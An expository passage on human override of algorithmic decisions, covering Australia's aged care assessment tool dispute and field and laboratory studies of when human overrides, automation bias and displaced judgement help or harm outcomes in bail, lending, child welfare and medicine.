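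Individual complaints give a better idea of what can go wrong. Ageing Australia, which represents care providers, said it had more than 150 examples of incorrect outcomes, according to Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool*. The Medical Republic reported that the tool had rated some people as needing less support than they were already receiving. If these examples hold up, they are enough to show that some way of correcting results is needed, but 150 cases collected by an organisation with a stake in the issue can't show how often the algorithm is wrong.

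### Correcting answers instead of results

By April 2026 the complaints had reached the Ombudsman, who announced an investigation that month. The Ombudsman's 2025 report on automated welfare cancellations had covered a different government system. The Australian Human Rights Commission called human oversight, transparency and review essential in *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026). Twenty-one federal politicians from several parties signed an open letter asking the government to restore human oversight.

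In June, Health Minister Mark Butler announced a three-month review of the tool, but the review did not cover human oversight, according to *Human oversight not part of IAT review as Senator Ruston proposes new laws* (Egan, 2026). The department also added a way to correct errors after an assessment. An expert quoted in The Medical Republic's *IAT 'fix' labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing* said the function was inefficient and avoided the deeper questions about the tool.

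If an assessor has wrongly recorded that a woman can shower alone, someone can correct the answer and she may get a higher level. Correcting answers doesn't help if they are all right and the level is still too low. The department has set up an escalation process for complex cases, but this is narrower than a general power for delegates to substitute their own decision.

Staff who can change answers but not results may also be tempted to enter inaccurate answers to get the result they want. An assessor who is sure that someone needs level 4, and knows that one more "can't do without help" would produce it, could simply add that answer. Nobody has reported how often this happens. If it does, it would distort the data that the department uses to monitor the algorithm, because the records would make people look sicker than they are and their levels look suitable. An open override would instead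 record the disagreement and the reason for it.

### The Senate's bill

On 2 July 2026 the Senate passed a bill to restore the override, against the votes of the governing Labor party. Opposition senator Anne Ruston had introduced the bill, and Pocock and the Greens co-sponsored it. In their statement *Labor's failed aged care reforms cop another whack from the Senate* (2026), the Greens claimed that the algorithm was consistently underassessing people, including some with motor neurone disease.

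The bill would let qualified assessors overturn a result if they believe the tool has underestimated someone's needs or priority. Like the clinic's rule that nurses may only raise a patient's urgency, this override works in only one direction. It protects people from too little care, the more dangerous error, but it can only increase spending or lengthen the queue, so the department's argument about limited money applies to it.

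On the day of the vote, Aged Care Minister Sam Rae promised that the government would devise its own form of human oversight (Egan, 2026, *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm*). The opposition replied that only legislation could guarantee it. In August the Senate voted to scrap the automated assessments, according to the Greens' *Labor humiliation*. Neither vote had changed the law by late October.

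### The Ombudsman's report

In an investigation report published on 26 October 2026, the Ombudsman found that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) summarises the report. One of the Ombudsman's main concerns was that assessors couldn't change a result even when they judged it clinically inappropriate. Another was that the public information didn't adequately explain how answers lead to results.

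The Ombudsman found that the department had not complied with two recommendations of the royal commission on Robodebt, an earlier scheme that automated the recovery of supposed welfare debts, with devastating results. The commission had recommended that people be able to challenge an automated decision and read a plain explanation of the reasons for it, and that agencies publish the rules and algorithms they use. It had also recommended that a body monitor and audit such decisions.

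Peter Willcocks, a member of the government's own aged care advisory panel, had already compared the new system to Robodebt. But Robodebt raised debts without a proper legal basis, whereas the aged care algorithm appears to do what the law requires. Delegates who follow its results are acting lawfully, so a court may be less able to help someone given the wrong level than it was to help people with false debts.

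The Ombudsman said the tool was a "technological black box" unless the department made it more transparent. In the October 2025 emails, a department official had written that it was not a black box model and that independent experts could examine it. Both descriptions are fair, because a statistician could check the regression equations in an afternoon, but only if the department releases them. The department published information about the classification algorithm on 6 October 2026, 20 days before the Ombudsman's report came out. The Ombudsman welcomed this, but was unsure whether it gave independent experts enough detail to recalculate people's results.

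In its response, the department cited the 22,000 trial assessments and the more than 200,000 from 2024–25. The Ombudsman answered that the trials and consultations had involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. The Ombudsman did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct or establish how often they were wrong. The report therefore provides strong evidence about how the department ran and explained the system, but very little about the algorithm's accuracy.

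A test of accuracy would be fairly simple. Several experienced assessors could independently choose a level for the same few hundred people, without seeing the algorithm's result. If they mostly agreed with each other and disagreed with the algorithm, that would be good reason to suspect the algorithm. If they disagreed with each other as much as with the algorithm, the department's case for consistency would be much stronger. Researchers would still have to follow people over time to find out whether those with less funding had more falls or went into residential care sooner.

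The Ombudsman recommended a law that would let delegates substitute their own decision if a result is clinically inappropriate or not in the older person's best interests. This seems broader than the Senate's bill, since a result can be clinically inappropriate because it is too high. "Best interests" is a rather loose test for allocating limited money, because more care will be in almost anyone's interests. The clinical test would be easier to apply consistently.

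The department "noted" the recommendation without committing to act on it, and pointed to its escalation process. The government expects to open a review route for exceptional circumstances in January 2027. It has also announced an independent review of how the tool sets levels and priorities, with a report due in the first half of 2027. Until the new route opens, an assessor who thinks someone at level 3 needs level 4 still has to approve level 3 if the answers are correct.

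### The planned disability budget tool

Australia is moving in a similar direction with disability support. The National Disability Insurance Scheme plans to use computer-guided tools to generate people's budgets after a needs assessment, according to Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care*. People with Disability Australia (PWDA) has asked the government to reconsider, objecting that it is planning automated decisions while counting on saving billions of dollars on disability support.

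## Do people improve decisions when they override?

Australia's aged care assessors lost the power to change a funding level before anyone had established whether their changes did more good than harm. Knowing how often they used it wouldn't settle the question, since the clinic's two nurses had the same override rate and only one of them reduced the number of errors. The gap can be much wider than theirs. Suppose two offices each produce 1,000 results, of which 60 are wrong, and the staff of each office override 50:

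| | First office | Second office |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong results before overrides | 60 | 60 |
| Wrong results corrected | 40 | 5 |
| Right results spoiled | 10 | 45 |
| Wrong results afterwards | 30 | 100 |

The gain from overriding, wrong results corrected minus right results spoiled, is 30 in the first office and −40 in the second.

Staff who drew 50 of the 1,000 results out of a hat and reversed them would correct about three and spoil 47, ending with 104 errors, so the second office is barely better than the hat. To break even, staff have to be right in half of their overrides, which is hard when only 6% of the results are wrong to begin with. (With more than two possible results it is harder still, because a person can also replace one wrong result with another.)

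A simple count of errors also ignores how serious each one is. In *Believing in Analytics*, Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca describe pricing software that priced a textbook at $23 million, and another case in which thousands of products went on sale for a penny, costing many small sellers as much as £100,000. A manager who caught one such price could get hundreds of ordinary ones slightly wrong and still save money overall. Many field studies therefore measure profits, injuries or missed court dates instead of counting errors.

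### Outcomes that nobody sees

To judge whether an override improved or worsened a decision, a researcher has to know what would have happened without the override, and often nobody can know that. A bank that refuses a loan never finds out whether the borrower would have repaid it, nor does a manager learn how long a rejected applicant would have stayed. Researchers call this the *selective labels* problem because the decision determines which cases have an outcome (a "label") in the data.

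The problem can make one kind of override look much better than another. In many American courts, a bail judge uses a risk score to help decide whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. Suppose the software recommends release and the judge chooses jail. A jailed defendant can't skip court, so the override looks like a success even if the defendant would have turned up on time. If the judge instead releases somebody against the software's recommendation, any missed hearing or new arrest goes on the record, so a raw count of failures makes strict judges look better than they are.

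Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. The judges overrode the algorithm in 18% of cases. They rejected 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain.

The researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they asked how much misconduct there would have been if the court had released the 80% with the lowest risk scores. Without this step, a judge could seem skilful just by releasing fewer people. But some of those low-scoring defendants had been kept in jail, so nobody knew how they would have behaved if released.

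To fill the gap, the researchers used the court's rota, which assigns judges almost at random, so different judges see similar defendants. Suppose, with invented figures, that 14% of released defendants commit misconduct when judges release 80% of low-scoring defendants, and 15% do when judges release 90%. Extending that trend to a 100% release rate gives an estimate of 16% if all low-scoring defendants had been released.

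By this method, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%, compared with the algorithm at the same release rates. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% would have done better to choose their overrides by flipping a coin. The remaining 10% beat the algorithm.

These figures depend heavily on the extrapolation. Without it, assuming only that anywhere from none to all of the detained defendants would have committed misconduct, the share of judges doing worse than the algorithm could be anything from 0% to 98%. Other methods of extrapolation gave similar figures, which is reassuring. The study also measures overrides only by misconduct, because the law there lets judges consider nothing else, so a judge who released a risky defendant out of concern for the defendant's children would look unskilled.

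### Experiments with the power to override

A company can measure the effect of overrides without judging each one by allowing more discretion in some places than in others and comparing the overall results. Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power*, report an experiment at a car parts retailer whose merchants could override a data-driven tool. The overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% overall, but raised it for products in the growth stage and lowered it for products whose sales had matured or were declining. If the tool relied on past sales, it had little data on new products, for which a merchant's knowledge of the trade may be most useful.

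Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, ran a randomised experiment with 428 lenders. The lenders were suppliers that let business customers pay later, and they subscribed to a service whose neural network recommended a credit limit for each customer. Half of them got an on-screen slider, set to the recommended limit, with an instruction to move it to "incorporate your expertise and private information". The others saw only the recommendation but could still depart from it, so the experiment compared more discretion with less.

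The lenders with the slider departed further from the recommendations, and their customers' later payments and credit scores improved more. However, the improvement in credit risk came only from private firms with neither public accounts nor social media pages. The slider made no detectable difference for public companies or for private ones on social media.

Where lenders faced strong competition for a borrower, those with the slider ended up with worse credit risks but more sales. This may have been deliberate, since a supplier can accept some late payers in return for orders. The model predicted only late payment, so measuring decisions by that target alone would have made these overrides look like mistakes.

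It is less clear that private information explains the gains. *Technology is changing lending*, a published discussion of the experiment, points out that the extra departures mostly involved newer clients, whom lenders had had little time to learn about, and seemed larger for public companies than for private ones. The slider may have helped partly by making lenders review their credit limits.

The most convincing recent trial gave an algorithm to people who had been deciding without one. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, studied a Colorado county where teams of about five social workers choose which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. For randomly chosen families, the team could see a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that the child would enter foster care within two years. Nobody had to look at the score or follow it.

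The trial covered 4,681 children. Children whose teams had access to the score went on to have 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the teams investigated about the same share of families as before. Statewide hospital records supplied outcomes for all the children, including those nobody investigated, which largely removes the selective labels problem. The effect on the main measure, an index of hospital visits associated with maltreatment, was only just statistically significant (p = 0.046), so the evidence isn't overwhelming.

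Teams with the score investigated high-scoring children no more often than teams without it, so obeying the score doesn't explain this result. The teams also had the new allegation, which the software never received. A child with no history at the agency may get a low score even when the caller describes sexual abuse, while a child with a long history will probably get a high score even if the caller describes nothing that legally counts as abuse.

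The algorithm never decided alone in the trial, which would have been legally and practically impossible. Grimon and Mills therefore had to estimate how it would have performed alone, and concluded that teams with the score would probably have done better. This estimate bears more directly on overrides than the rest of the study, but it is weaker evidence than the randomised comparison.

### A faulty score, a job test and ambulance calls

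Staff on the child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, see a score from 1 to 20. For a time, a fault made the software misread some of its data, often as zeros, and display the wrong score. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) used this accidental test to find out whether staff had noticed, comparing the displayed scores with recalculated ones. Their data covered 11,802 referrals from before and after the county introduced the scoring tool in 2016.

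Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, and around 30% of the rest. The agency then provided services in more than half of the underestimated cases that staff had investigated, compared with 15% of the others. Staff responded much less clearly to scores that were too high, except at the top of the scale.

This is good evidence that experienced staff can catch a malfunction, but weaker evidence that they can beat software that works. The staff could look up the same records the software had misread, and they had learned to do the job before the score was introduced. The recalculated score is only an estimate of risk, and there is no record of how many of the uninvestigated families needed services.

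Hiring managers who appeared to override a test's ratings more often than others with similar applicants made worse hires on average. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) covers 15 firms that introduced the test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. The software rated each applicant green, yellow or red. The jobs typically lasted about three months, and greens stayed 12 days longer on average than yellows, who stayed 17 days longer than reds (Carrier Management, 2015).

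Comparing managers this way avoids guessing how long the rejected applicants would have stayed, but nobody assigned the managers at random, so the frequent overriders may have run workplaces that people were more eager to leave. Length of stay is also a narrow measure, because a manager may reasonably prefer an excellent worker who stays two months to a poor one who stays three.

The selective labels problem is milder for ambulance calls, because paramedics usually reach the patient whichever priority the dispatcher picks. Clawson, Olola and colleagues (2007), in *Accuracy of emergency medical dispatchers' subjective ability*, used a year of records from the London Ambulance Service, whose dispatchers could raise the priority recommended by an automated protocol. If the dispatchers were picking out sicker patients, paramedics should have found emergencies more often among the calls dispatchers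 raised than among those they left alone.

Clawson and colleagues found no significant difference, and concluded that the protocol is more accurate than dispatchers' judgement. That conclusion is too strong, because the study was too small to show whether the dispatchers' judgement was useless or rather good. The odds ratio for an urgent journey to hospital was 0.89, where 1 means no difference, but the range of uncertainty was 0.34 to 2.33. For cardiac arrest, the range was 0 to 41. The lead author also worked for the International Academies of Emergency Dispatch, the body behind the protocol.

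These are the main field studies side by side:

| Who decided | Study | Size | Design, and how it dealt with unseen outcomes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bail judges | Angelova and colleagues | 37,855 cases, 62 judges | Near-random assignment of judges; extrapolation to defendants in jail | Misconduct up 2.4 points; 10% of judges beat the algorithm |
| Child welfare hotline staff | De-Arteaga and colleagues | 11,802 referrals | Software fault; recalculated scores as the standard | Staff caught many scores that were too low |
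| Retail merchants | Kesavan and Kushwaha | One car-parts retailer | Field experiment; effect on profit | Profitability down 5.77%, but up for growing products |
| Trade lenders | Costello and colleagues | 428 lenders | Random access to a slider; results for whole portfolios | Lower credit risk, only for very opaque borrowers |
| Hiring managers | Hoffman and colleagues | 15 firms | Comparison of managers with similar applicants | Worse hires where managers overrode more |
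| Ambulance dispatchers | Clawson and colleagues | One year of London records | Paramedics' findings at the scene | No significant difference, with wide uncertainty |
| Child protection teams | Grimon and Mills | 4,681 children | Random access to a score; hospital records for all children | 21% fewer injury admissions with the score |

The studies make different comparisons, so it would be a mistake to count the rows for and against. The bail study compares judges with the algorithm alone. The Colorado trial compares people with a score to people without one, and the slider experiment compares more discretion with less. To find the number of results people corrected minus the number they spoiled, a researcher has to compare their final decisions with what the software would have decided alone.

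### What the meta-analyses average over

That comparison is easy in a laboratory, where researchers can give people cases with known answers. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people and AI together did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two did better alone.

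The second figure combines two opposite results, so it does not prove that people should stop overriding. When the AI was better alone, the combination did worse than the AI by 0.54 standard deviations. In more than 95% of the systems, people made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so in the experiments where the AI was better alone, their departures from it mostly did more harm than good. When people were better alone, the combination beat them by 0.46 standard deviations and the AI by even more, so their departures from the AI helped.

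Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the difference with three tasks from one set of experiments, two of which show it most clearly:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together | Net change from AI alone, per 100 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% | 4 more errors |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% | 17 fewer errors |

The software was equally accurate on both tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when the software is wrong. People who spot fake reviews at barely better than chance have little basis for disagreeing with the software.

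The overall average also combines results from doctors, students and paid online workers, and measures as different as accuracy and the quality of written work. About 85% of the results came from tasks in which people chose among fixed options. Nearly all the variation between results reflected real differences rather than chance, so −0.23 is a poor forecast for any particular clinic or court. The benchmark is also slightly harsh, because it uses whichever of the two did better once the results are in, which favours the luckier one, whereas an office has to choose in advance.

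In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone published an update in *AutoAnalysis* that covers only generative AI, the kind that writes text or makes images. It combined 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in their earlier analysis. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. They did worse than whichever was better, people alone or AI alone, by 0.35 standard deviations, but only 171 of the results came from experiments that had tested the AI alone.

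The update probably contains some errors, because AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and researchers checked only samples of 30 papers at each stage. It also leaves out rule-based tools and simple predictive models, and therefore most of the systems in the field studies above. Still, the earlier pattern persisted with newer technology. The update also found better results where people and AI handled different parts of a task. The 2024 analysis found no clear effect of such a division, but only three of its experiments assigned the parts in advance.

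### What separates good overrides from bad ones

Private information is the most obvious possible explanation for why some overrides help, and several of the field results fit it. People did best with very opaque borrowers, new products and allegations that the software never received. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in small-business lending in China. The lender used people alone from 2016 to 2020 and AI alone from 2021 to mid-2023, according to the study's slides, *The value of Man in AI and Man*. It then let loan officers decide after seeing the AI's recommendation. Officers added more profit beyond the AI's recommendations when they used more "soft" information, the kind that is hard to put into a form.

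But people can also misuse private information, as Meehl warned. Angelova and colleagues tested this by building a second algorithm that imitated the judges' decisions using only the data the original algorithm had. The judges who had beaten the original algorithm also beat their imitation, so their extra information must have helped. The other judges did worse than their imitation. Their extra information mostly added noise, and they would have made better decisions by consistently following their own usual patterns.

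In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. In their decisions, the weaker judges also gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which is not a particularly good predictor of misconduct.

People don't necessarily know more than an algorithm in hard cases. In a randomised experiment on car loans, *Rise of the Machines* found that an algorithm produced 10.2% higher profits and 6.8% lower default rates than human underwriters. The underwriters did about as well as the algorithm on simple, low-risk loans but worse on risky and complex ones. In the Colorado trial, by contrast, almost all the benefit of the score came in complex referrals. The score summarised the family's history, which left social workers more time to interpret the new allegation, something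 the software couldn't do. Underwriters have no such advantage if a loan is complex only because it involves more numbers.

Selective labels hide outcomes from staff as well as researchers, which makes it harder for staff to learn which of their hunches to trust. A judge never finds out that a jailed defendant was harmless, but may hear on the news about a released one who was dangerous. This uneven feedback may distort later decisions. Angelova and colleagues found that after hearing a case in which someone had been arrested for serious violence while on release, the weaker judges became much more likely to detain other, low-risk defendants, with no detectable change in misconduct rates.

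None of these field studies tested whether regular feedback improves overrides. An office that wants to try it could follow up cases in which staff gave more help or freedom than the software recommended, since those outcomes are visible. Outcomes are harder to assess when staff gave less. Showing staff only the visible outcomes could teach them to be too strict, because every failure they saw would follow a lenient override.

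Differences in skill are large and hard to detect from a CV. The judges who beat the algorithm had similar demographics, politics and years of experience to the rest, although they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. The study could not reliably identify them individually, even with an average of about 610 cases and roughly 110 overrides per judge, so its results could not be used to let only the good judges override. A manager whose staff each override 20 results a year is unlikely to be able to rank them by skill, and would learn more from reviewing the reasons they gave.

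Incentives can make overrides worse even when people have both skill and information. A loan officer who earns a bonus for every loan has a reason to judge a weak application favorably. Chen and colleagues found that officers added less to profits where their interests conflicted with the lender's. In the car-loan experiment, too, the algorithm's lead was greater at the cut-offs where such conflicts were more likely.

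Public pressure may change decisions without improving them. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before an election, judges up for re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. The judges' behavior returned to normal shortly afterwards, and misconduct rates hardly changed.

In a study of bail decisions, Albright found that lenient recommendations from software increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. One explanation is that judges who follow the recommendation take less of the blame if something goes wrong. The same incentive could lead people not to override a result they suspect is wrong.

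ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) reports a field experiment by Tian Lu, an information systems researcher, in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when encouraged to question the AI's recommendations instead of accepting them automatically. This advice probably suits people who agree with the software too readily. It would make less sense for the bail judges, who already rejected more than half of the recommendations to detain.

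An employer might instead limit how far staff can move a result. Suppose a loan officer may change a recommended credit limit of $100,000 by no more than 10%. The cap limits the damage if the officer has a mistaken hunch about the customer. But if the customer's only warehouse burned down last night and the right limit is $20,000, the lowest the officer can go is $90,000. A cap therefore works best against frequent small misjudgements, and worst in the rare cases where private information justifies a large change.

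The slider experiment gives another reason for caution about caps. Lenders made their largest adjustments for two groups of borrowers, and a cap would have limited the adjustments for both. Discretion reduced credit risk for very opaque borrowers but increased it for borrowers the lenders were competing over.

A rule requiring a second person's approval can apply to overrides of any size. In Allegheny County, hotline staff needed a supervisor's approval to decide against investigating a family whose displayed risk of foster care was in the top range. They still left 34% of these families uninvestigated, and 43% of those whose displayed score was wrong and should have been below that range. The rule evidently didn't stop people from overriding, and they did so somewhat more often when the score was wrongly in the top range than when it belonged there. But staff investigated 57% of the families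 wrongly placed in that range, and the study had no comparison group without the rule, so we can't tell whether the rule improved the overrides.

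## When does automation displace judgement it cannot replace?

Override records contain only the disagreements that people acted on. Suppose a nurse at the clinic reads a patient's form and suspects a stroke, then sees that the software has chosen level 3 and decides it must be right. The records show agreement, although the nurse has abandoned a correct judgement in favour of the software's error.

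*Displacement* occurs in a case when the person alone would have been right, the system is wrong, and the final decision follows the system. It is an event that researchers can count, unlike automation bias, which is a tendency in people. If the nurse would have picked level 3 without the software, the decision is just as bad, but no displacement has occurred.

### How to count displaced judgements

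Displacement is hard to measure because researchers need to know what the person would have decided alone. In the most direct design, each participant answers without help, sees the system's result, and then keeps or changes the answer. The researchers know the right answers and usually plant errors in some of the results, because a good system might make only one error in 50 cases, which is too few to study. They count it as displacement when a participant changes a right answer to the system's wrong one.

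*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 people of similar age, from nine countries, who had attended university. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. On the easier rounds with AI advice, the comparison group switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 9.0% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%.

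Those percentages include trials in which the AI was right, where displacement was impossible. Among only the trials with wrong advice, and after adjusting for differences such as age and knowledge of AI, the estimates were 18.2% for the public and 8.3% for the cadets. An office that tracks displacement needs a rate based only on cases with wrong advice. Otherwise, staff will seem more vigilant when the model improves, even if they are just as likely to follow its errors.

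The design may understate displacement in the workplace, because people who have just committed themselves to an answer may defend it, whereas staff in many offices see the system's result first. Planted errors may also be easier or harder to spot than real ones, which often cluster outside the validated range. And people sometimes change their minds without any advice, so a careful study needs a comparison group that answers twice without seeing a result.

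*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) tested how experts responded to a working model's real errors rather than planted ones. Twenty-eight pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, then did so again two weeks later with the model's estimates on the screen. The study counted an estimate as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, the minimum for a certain DNA test. In 38 of 560 cases (about 7%), an expert who had been right alone moved to the wrong side along with the model. In 29 cases, a right estimate from the model led an expert to correct a wrong one.

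Some of the 38 may reflect ordinary inconsistency, since nobody repeated the task without the model. For example, an expert who drifted from 26% to 24% would count as displaced if the model was also wrongly below the line. The model brought the experts' estimates closer to the truth on average, with the typical error falling from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points when they had no time limit. But it moved slightly more estimates across the line in the wrong direction than in the right one.

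### Wrong advice to doctors

The best-known medical experiment found much larger effects. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, the radiologists believed that a new AI product had suggested a rating for each image, but the researchers had simulated the product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%.

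Part of that fall reflects the help that good suggestions gave rather than displacement, because the comparison is between good and bad suggestions. A hospital would also be unlikely to keep using a product that was wrong on 30% of images. Still, a radiologist who gets 20% right with bad suggestions is very probably doing worse than they would with no suggestions.

A later eye-tracking study suggests how this happens. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that radiologists' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly gave no sign of a cancer. They also made fewer and shorter fixations on those images. The AI had therefore changed what the radiologists saw as well as how much they trusted their own view. A radiologist who never looks at the suspicious spot can't form an opinion about it that would lead them to override the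 AI.

Language models have brought the same problem to diagnosis in general. In a randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025, 44 doctors had 75 minutes to work through six written cases, with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the recommendations contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that this group scored an average of 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% in the other group. Their first-choice diagnosis was right 76.1% of the time, compared with 90.5% in the other group. If both groups did equally well on the three unaltered cases, the gap in correct first-choice diagnoses on the altered cases was roughly 29 percentage points, twice the overall gap.

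These doctors did not have to use the recommendations, but about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. The trial had no group without ChatGPT, so it shows that bad advice is worse than good advice, but not that it is worse than no advice.

People can interpret an image correctly and still let a wrong automated estimate change their decision. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with trainee radiologists, some AI risk estimates conflicted with the image. In 19.4% of the cases where the trainees had put the image in the correct BI-RADS category, they still changed the patient's treatment plan to follow the wrong estimate. A hospital that checked only the categories would have missed these errors.

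People are poor at noticing when advice has made their judgement worse. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (Hayden, Blanco and colleagues, 2026), 185 medical students ranked possible diagnoses before and after using a chatbot. Accuracy improved for 65 students and worsened for 26. Both groups rated the chatbot as more influential than the remaining students did, so they knew it had affected their answers but apparently not whether it had made them better or worse. Asking staff whether the software misleads them is therefore a bad way to measure displacement.

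### Experience and training

Experience generally reduces the effect, but by very different amounts. In the mammography experiment, very experienced radiologists still lost 37 percentage points. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers judged brain scans with and without AI markings, some of which pointed to harmless features:

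| | Inexperienced | Moderately experienced | Very experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms rated correctly, right suggestion | 79.7% | 81.3% | 82.3% |
| Mammograms rated correctly, wrong suggestion | 19.8% | 24.8% | 45.5% |
| Brain scans rated unremarkable, no AI | 63.3% | 60.0% | 63.3% |
| Brain scans rated unremarkable, false AI finding | 23.3% | 46.7% | 63.3% |

The bottom right figure is weak evidence of immunity, because each group made only 30 of these ratings, and nine readers split into three groups are too few to show much about experts in general. The pathology study supports the direction of the effect, since more experienced participants moved less towards the model's estimate, as did those who had been more confident when working alone.

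The evidence on training is weaker. All 44 doctors in the Pakistani trial had completed a 20-hour course that included critical evaluation of AI output, and AI errors still lowered their scores. The course didn't fully protect them, but the trial can't show whether it helped because there was no untrained group. The West Point cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public, and their training may be one reason. But they were also better at recognising the aircraft, with 77% of practice rounds right against the public's 52%, and they took the test three years later, when AI was more familiar. Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores and knowledge of AI, but not for the difference in year.

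Warnings about particular cases may work better than a general course. In a 2026 trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors with AI training reviewed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate errors. One group also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on ratings by three other language models. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with an uncertainty range of 1.4 to 13.9. The traffic light depends on the other models not making the same mistake. There was no particular reason for them to make the errors that researchers had planted, but models trained on similar data may well share errors that arise naturally.

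Some of the alarming results come from participants with little reason to care about the answer. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that many studies reporting automation bias had used paid online workers on unfamiliar tasks, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. When experts did something close to their real job, evidence of the bias was much weaker or absent. This is a reason for caution about the online studies, but it doesn't explain the mammography results. Even radiologists, however, may take less care when no patient is waiting for the result.

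### Good advice that people reject

People also ignore software when it is right. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, found over-reliance or related biases in ten of them, but it also found that clinicians dismissed alerts and distrusted good output. In some studies, trust collapsed after clinicians saw the AI make errors, even though it was performing as well as expected. The experts in Rosbach and colleagues' study were likewise reluctant to accept suggestions that contradicted their first estimate, whether or not the suggestions were right.

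In 1988 the crew of the warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. Kahn and colleagues recount that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

Their own experiment seems to show that people reject good advice far more often than they follow bad advice. They report that the public rejected right advice in 45.1% of trials and the cadets in 44.4%. These figures are probably much too high. The AI was right in only about half of the trials, so the cadets would have had to reject nearly nine in ten right recommendations. Given how well they did in practice, most must already have chosen the answer the AI then recommended. The count seems to include people who kept their answer because the AI agreed with it.

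People can become less likely to follow bad advice without becoming more likely to reject good advice. In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, doctors and medical students diagnosed ear infections with advice from an invented AI. On an index where values above 1 mean that the AI misled people on balance, the students scored 1.4 and doctors with at least 11 years' experience scored 0.9. On a similar index for sticking to wrong answers despite good advice, the students scored 1.1 and the experienced doctors 0.68. The experienced doctors were better at telling good advice from bad, which is more useful than trusting the AI more or less overall.

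Reliance also varies between professions and tasks. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study of mostly nurses, found that participants accepted half of the incorrect recommendations, even though they rated them as less trustworthy on average. It contrasts this with a study of 223 dermatologists who mostly kept to their own opinions rather than relying on AI. A manager who has read only about automation bias might warn the dermatologists against trusting the software, when they probably need encouragement to trust it more.

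### Overrides that existed only on paper

Outside experiments, employers can add to the pressure to accept an algorithm's decision. In Poland's employment offices, where heavy workloads and wary managers discouraged overrides, staff rarely changed the category that the algorithm gave a jobseeker.

The process also narrowed the clerk's judgement before the algorithm ran. Niklas explains in *Profiling the unemployed* that clerks asked questions that sounded open but had fixed answers. "What is the main obstacle for returning to the job market?" had 22 possible answers. The system scored each entry from 0 to 8, according to GISWatch, and the total decided the jobseeker's category. It put 2% of jobseekers in the first category, 65% in the second and 33% in the third. People in the third category had less chance of getting help, and single mothers, disabled people and rural residents were more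 likely to be placed there.

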